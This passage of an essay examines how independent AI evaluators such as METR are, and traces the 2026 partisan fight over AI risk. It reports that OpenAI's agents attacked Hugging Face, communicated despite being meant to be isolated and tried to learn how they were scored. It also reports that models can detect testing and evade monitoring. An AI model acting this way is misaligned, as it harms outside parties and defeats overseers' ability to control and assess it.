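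Medicine and science have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a conflict changed a finding, but these rules exist because outsiders usually can't tell whether one has.

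### What METR published about the companies

METR's 2026 reports are the best evidence for its independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report in response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They had six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined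 the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

OpenAI also published its own account. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found that the account mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little reflection on the company's decisions. He found METR's report far more revealing. In this case, outside investigators told the public things the company had not.

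Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human interests. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after Anthropic commented.

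Two weeks later, Anthropic used its power to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement between them let METR say that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material.

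A dispute over a single number shows what such a report adds. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

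### How much the criticism proves

METR does not simply write what companies want, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these reviews. But in both autumn reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business. It is easier to tell a company that its argument is weak than to tell it to withdraw a model. METR may well have been right about the risk, in which case the reviews did not test whether it would report a high risk when there was one.

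We also see only the reports that companies allow. When a company can veto a review, its published reviews may be the mildest ones. METR's later right to disclose redactions is an improvement because readers at least know that something is missing.

Some findings that embarrass Anthropic also support its politics. For example, if AI is doubling the speed of research, Amodei has a better case for a slowdown. METR's donors tend to worry about losing control of AI, so METR may be under more pressure to exaggerate the danger than to hide it. A critic like David Sacks could reasonably want some evaluators who doubt the danger is so great.

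A useful test would be whether METR treats similar conduct at Anthropic and OpenAI alike. So far there are too few reports to tell, and METR had different access for each. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that industry sceptics consider METR's ties to Anthropic a "non-starter" for its competitors, and that some people with Washington connections are thinking of founding rival evaluators. Competing evaluators could make the comparison easier, provided that companies can't choose the most lenient one.

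### Who pays and who chooses

A company that pays its evaluator can threaten to stop paying. Governments could pay evaluators instead, using taxes or a mandatory fee on every frontier developer. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks for their own supervision in this way, and a bank can't reduce its fee if it dislikes an examiner.

Such a fee works only if the company can't choose who receives it. American lenders could change supervisors by changing their type of charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to an agency with a reputation for gentler supervision, and a year later its troubles forced it to sell itself. Congress later abolished that agency. Public money also gives politicians some control over the evaluator, and the Defense Department's attempt to blacklist Anthropic is a reason to worry about that.

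The best evidence for random assignment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

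The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment achieved alone. There is also no measure of an AI system's safety as simple as a chimney's smoke, which an inspector can measure twice. And random assignment makes little difference while only a handful of groups can do the work. Developers could start with a central fund and a second team to repeat part of each assessment, then add random assignment once there are more evaluators.

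### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation replaces evaluators before they grow too close to a company. After Enron, Congress required the partner leading an audit to change every five years, but let the accounting firm stay. The European Union makes large listed companies change accounting firms too, usually after ten years. The drawback is that a new firm lacks its predecessor's knowledge of the company. When the GAO asked large accounting firms in 2003 about requiring companies to change firms, nearly all expected the first year's audit to cost at least 20% more.

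Five years would be far too long for AI, but replacing all six METR employees at once would leave newcomers struggling to understand systems that change every few months. Replacing one or two at a time would be better.

A cooling-off period stops an evaluator from going straight to work for a company they evaluated. American law bars senior bank examiners who recently had a major role in supervising a bank from working for that bank for a year after they leave the government. Congress passed the rule in 2004, after Senate investigators found that the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank had taken a job there. Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money.

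A ban like this would make it harder for METR to recruit, since a year is a long time in AI and its staff could earn much more elsewhere. Donors could pay evaluators during that year. A milder rule would require anyone who starts discussing a job with a company to stop working on its assessment at once. METR could adopt that rule without waiting for a law, and it would have covered the case Bak-Coleman found.

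### A legal right of access

None of these measures helps if a company can end the evaluators' access. A law requiring frontier developers to admit evaluators, as banks must admit their supervisors, would answer Gyges's most serious objection. The law could give the right of entry to government inspectors or to approved private evaluators.

Bank supervision also shows that a legal right of access does not guarantee independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. His interviewees described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and one said he had seen capture set in within three weeks. Although the supervisors worked for a public institution and the banks could not send them away, they came to see things as the banks did, which is the cultural capture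 that Carpenter and Moss describe.

METR publishes its conclusions, so critics can challenge them, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential and outsiders can't judge whether an examiner was too lenient. A law on evaluators' access should therefore also protect their right to publish. It could also let a public agency read the full report and decide whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only spares the company embarrassment, a decision Anthropic now makes itself.

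## The partisan fight over AI risk, 2026

An evaluator's findings can improve policy only if politicians and voters judge them on their content. Doing so became harder in September 2026. On September 8, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Within a week, President Trump called such warnings a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. By September 24, a memo about effective altruists' views on shrimp, veganism and abortion was circulating in the White House.

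### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, mostly at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought people were underestimating what AI could do.

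A day later, more than 100 million people or automated accounts had viewed Coxon's post. Anthropic did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. More than twenty members of Congress called for action.

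In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared it would under pressure to race. He also feared that models were becoming harder to monitor because they could detect when someone was testing them. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead.

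Elon Musk called the affair a "psyop", or psychological operation. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, made the fullest case that it was orchestrated. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, although Goertzel admits that the public can no longer check the exact figure. 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement's careers service, has advised people to join AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a believer who entered the industry with an agenda and timed his departure.

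Coxon did plan some of the publicity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything. That is ordinary for someone resigning in protest, and it does not show that anybody told him what to say. His earlier ties suggest that he may already have feared AI in 2022, and if he did, his resignation is poor evidence that working in a laboratory frightens people who arrive with an open mind. But those ties also make it less likely that he invented the fear for the 2026 elections, and Goertzel himself thinks it "seems heartfelt".

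Coxon's financial interests support the same conclusion. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he could not profit by inflating the company's value. He kept shares in OpenAI, which might gain if he damaged Anthropic, but his warning covered OpenAI too.

Timing can explain the size of the audience without a conspiracy. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon stumbled into a "powder keg". Many researchers had issued similar warnings to little effect, but Coxon's came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Coxon also attributed his reach to timing. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, remarks that if a paid campaign could win 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image.

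Some of the industry's supporters reportedly paid for posts that looked independent. Obsolete describes reporting by Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston on Build American AI, the nonprofit sister of the super PAC Leading the Future. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz and Johnston also connected the group to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If they are right, the same political network was paying for both the account that insulted people worried about AI and the one that posed as an extremist among them.

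### "Hoax", "Americanism" and shrimp

After Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development, Trump rebuffed them three times in three days, by the count in Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). The third rebuff was a series of Truth Social posts on Monday 14 September, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he saw efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview and assured the audience over a loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

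Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observes that Trump grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. A supporter who had never thought about AI could now tell which side to take. Trump's ally David Sacks had made this easier by describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm after Coxon's resignation was a coordinated operation, tied to the elections and to the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies.

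The Defense Department, still in court against Anthropic, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

The memo came in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy, in which the author, a Trump adviser outside the White House, blamed effective altruism for building an "AI-doom pipeline". He accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. How much effective altruists care about shrimp has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela as people who had built the movement's network,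 but did not directly connect them with the views on abortion and animals that he listed.

The administration also gave reasons that concern the policy itself. Its main argument is that a slowdown would give up the United States' lead over China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds a fear that slower development would bring down the stock market, which AI shares have lifted. A sensible government would consider both risks. They are strong reasons against an American slowdown that China doesn't join, but very weak ones against publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. They also don't depend on the danger being a hoax, since an official could accept that AI might kill millions and still think it safer for America to develop it first.

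Trump's and Sacks's explanations of the executives' motives are also hard to reconcile. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation, which he thought could cripple them. Sacks believes that Anthropic wants regulation because it would cripple competitors. If Trump is right that regulation could cripple their companies, the executives were asking for something against their interests, which is some evidence that they meant it.

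Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord, which recommends audits and internal controls for the danger he had dismissed. Perhaps the talks with the companies persuaded him, or perhaps a voluntary agreement was an easy way to calm the public. His allies had to defend a different position in October than they had in September.

### Are safety advocates a tribe?

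Critics of effective altruism think people in the movement come to fear AI because their friends do. The writer Ian Duncan argues this in an essay that Huxiu published in Chinese as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). He traces the fear to the rationalists, an internet community that grew up around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky after 2000. In December 2025, nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall for a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction, with a choir of 28 and lamps that went out one by one. Many of them worked for organisations that build AI or try to restrain it. Duncan says the people who evaluate AI models and the people who build them belong to the same core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances.

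Much of the essay is about the community's private lives, which are not evidence of whether AI is dangerous. The overlap between evaluators and evaluated is a better point, and METR has disclosed similar ties. People in a small circle hear the same arguments from the same friends, and someone who doubts those arguments could lose a job and a social life at once. The movement is also fairly uniform. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists that Forlini cites, 70 per cent leaned left, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with charity for the global poor and then moving them on to AI doom. We would see that shift whether people changed causes out of loyalty or because they found the arguments about AI convincing.

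In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagree. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them experienced forecasters, and paid them to read and debate for about eight weeks. At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

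Neither group changed its views much. Tribal loyalty could explain this among the worried, but the sceptics were just as stubborn and had no movement to be loyal to. The researchers found that the groups disagreed more about how the world would develop over the long run than about the next few years. Evidence about the long run is scarce, so people fall back on their general outlook. Twenty-two people are also too few to represent either camp.

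Fear of AI has spread well beyond the rationalists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had long academic careers before they began to warn about extinction in 2023. The survey of AI researchers that Scott Alexander cites also drew mostly on academics. Rationalists may have developed the argument and brought it to Washington, but tribal loyalty can't explain why so many outsiders accept it.

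The older quarrel between researchers who study present harms and those who study catastrophic risk is better evidence of tribalism, and it involves both camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the biases and costs of language models, responded in a statement that the letter distracted people with imaginary dangers while companies exploited workers and concentrated power. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence to the eugenics movement.

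The two camps have different priorities, and some present-harm researchers think talk of extinction mainly advertises the companies' products. But Gebru and her colleagues wanted a law requiring developers to document and disclose how they build their systems, and the open letter had called for auditing, liability for harm and a capable regulator. Both groups could have supported a disclosure law, but they mostly spent 2023 attacking each other.

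In experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. The experiments measured people's worries shortly after they read one text. Legislatures have limited time, so lawmakers who take up one danger might still neglect another.

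The advocates have some of the habits of a tribe, as their opponents do. That is a reason to give less weight to agreement among friends, and to support Duncan's proposals for mandatory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside oversight. It isn't a reason to reject a safety test, because the test gives the same result no matter who asked for it.

### Can a partisan government handle the problem?

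Another argument accepts that the danger may be real but denies that party politicians can deal with it. There was plenty of evidence for this in September 2026. Some months earlier, Anthropic's staff had asked whether Amodei could meet the president. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". A government that chooses technical advice this way will miss warnings from people it finds off-putting. Policy also changes with the party in power, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

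The pandemic showed what can happen when people's views of a danger become part of their party identity. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared the deaths of registered Republicans and Democrats in Florida and Ohio. After all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans. Yet the first Trump administration had run the programme that funded and sped up those vaccines. A highly partisan government had handled the politics badly but the technical problem well, so partisanship does not make every government programme fail.

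The objection that government is too partisan also applies to doing nothing. If the president is the only safeguard, the country's protection depends on one partisan politician and may be completely reversed at the next election. A statute is harder to change, and courts can enforce the duties it sets under either party. People who distrust partisan government therefore have reason to prefer fixed legal duties to a system that relies on the president's judgement.

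### Are voters as divided as their leaders?

The party gaps were small before the September campaign. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 that asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. That June the Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and how much they trusted the United States to regulate it effectively.

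| Answer | Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 3,128 | 79% | 88% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 5,023 | 50% | 51% |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 5,023 | 54% | 36% |

The parties differed little over whether AI was worrying or needed rules, and much more over whether the government would do the job properly. That larger gap probably reflects who was president as much as anything about AI. Gallup's question was also easy to agree with. It combined safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy would choose the rules, and respondents did not have to say which rules they would accept. The Californian poll on SB 1047 is a better test because it was about a particular bill. That bill also had support in both parties.

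Forlini cites a *Politico* poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. She suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its attacks. The poll shows that the fear was still common despite the attacks. But the figure covers the whole public, so it doesn't show whether Republicans had moved away from Democrats, and the poll came soon after Coxon's post and several alarming incidents. To measure the effect of Trump's campaign, we would need to ask Republicans and Democrats the same question before and after 14 September.

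Politicians have been less divided than Trump's posts imply. The 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws somewhat exaggerates their unity, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. But 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress against it. New York's RAISE Act passed the state senate by 58 votes to 1 in 2025. In Congress the main bills have had a sponsor from each party: Banks and Schiff on antitrust, Obernolte and Trahan on a federal standard, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on testing advanced models at the Energy Department. None has become law, so we don't know how many Republicans would vote for one against the president's wishes.

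The sharpest division has therefore been inside the Republican party. Trump, Sacks and many technology investors are on one side, and governors, senators such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and some of the movement's best-known media figures are on the other. Republican and Democratic voters disagreed with each other less than those Republican leaders did.

### What a party label can do to an opinion

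Opinions about AI may be easy to change, since few voters follow the subject closely. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested the effect of party labels on opinion in *Party over Policy* (2003). He gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, the label mattered much more than the content. Liberals supported the harsh programme if they believed Democrats did, and conservatives accepted the generous one if they believed Republicans backed it. Most participants thought they had judged the programme on its details.

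Trump can have the same effect. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump held a liberal position on an issue and others that he held a conservative one. They could do this because he had voiced both. Republicans, particularly those who knew little about politics, moved towards whichever position they thought was his. But the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that when people received a reasonably full description of a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did.

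The same design would work for AI. Researchers could describe a law like SB 53 to several thousand people and randomly assign them to hear that Trump supports it, that he opposes it, or nothing about his position. The difference in support between the first two groups would measure how far loyalty to Trump determines people's views of the law. The Accord makes both statements believable. The best-known experiments on AI messages have varied the harm described without mentioning a party, so for now the case that AI will become a polarised issue rests on analogy.

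Climate change is the usual analogy. In 1998 a little under half of Republicans and a similar share of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. Ten years later about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) studied three decades of news coverage and found that Republicans became more sceptical after Democratic politicians featured prominently in climate stories, and that Republican politicians' own statements played a smaller part.

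If AI follows this pattern, praise from prominent Democrats could hurt safety legislation more among Republicans than Trump's insults. The Democrats who will run Congress from January 2027 would then have a practical reason to let Republican sponsors speak for their bills. It helps that taking AI risk seriously, unlike taking climate change seriously, does not yet require either party's voters to give up something they already value, such as cheap petrol.

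### How the advocates have responded

Safety advocates have tried to build bipartisan coalitions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence without public support. By April 2026, labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a further declaration from the institute, which listed priorities including "Keeping Humans In Charge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

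Coalitions like this helped stop Congress from blocking state laws, and their members only had to oppose the same proposal. Writing a law is harder because they have to agree on what it should do. The Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. A union that wants to protect jobs and a church group worried about chatbots may both support human control of AI, then disagree over whether a law should pay for retraining, restrict chatbots for children or require testing models for bioweapons risks.

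Many advocates also lead with concrete harms and mention extinction later or not at all. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce videos and other material about AI safety, and some of the videos are about existing systems that behaved unexpectedly. A randomised trial published in March 2026 by the Social Change Lab, a British research group, gives some support to this approach. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

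The trial measured willingness to act, so extinction's low score doesn't mean people thought it unlikely or unimportant. They may have felt that nothing they did would prevent it. People who act out of concern for the environment will tend to ask for limits on data centres' water and electricity use, and a data centre that meets those limits can still be used to train a dangerous model. Gilardi and Hoes's experiments suggest that advocates don't have to choose between the two messages.

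The best message also depends on the audience. ControlAI, a campaign that talks openly about extinction, used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to support action on AI. A legislator who hears the whole argument in a private meeting can act on it, which a member of the public reading a leaflet mostly can't. Even so, Britain had not passed a law on advanced AI by the summer of 2026.

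Paying for videos reduces viewers' trust. The industry's supporters pay influencers too, and viewers of either side's videos may reasonably suspect that the speaker has no opinion of their own. Advocates who complain about Build American AI should at least make sure that every creator they fund discloses the funding in the video.

Distancing AI safety from effective altruism has worked least well. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and her brother has insisted that he isn't a member, but both still appeared in the memo. Their denials were also only partly convincing because, as Scribner points out, *Time* had found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders. The movement can't count on Democrats to defend it either. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs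 are "crazy" and dangerous.

Advocates would do better to admit the ties to effective altruism and recruit more people who don't have them. Republican attorneys general who have defended their states' AI laws, for example, have no such ties, so a memo about shrimp doesn't address their arguments.
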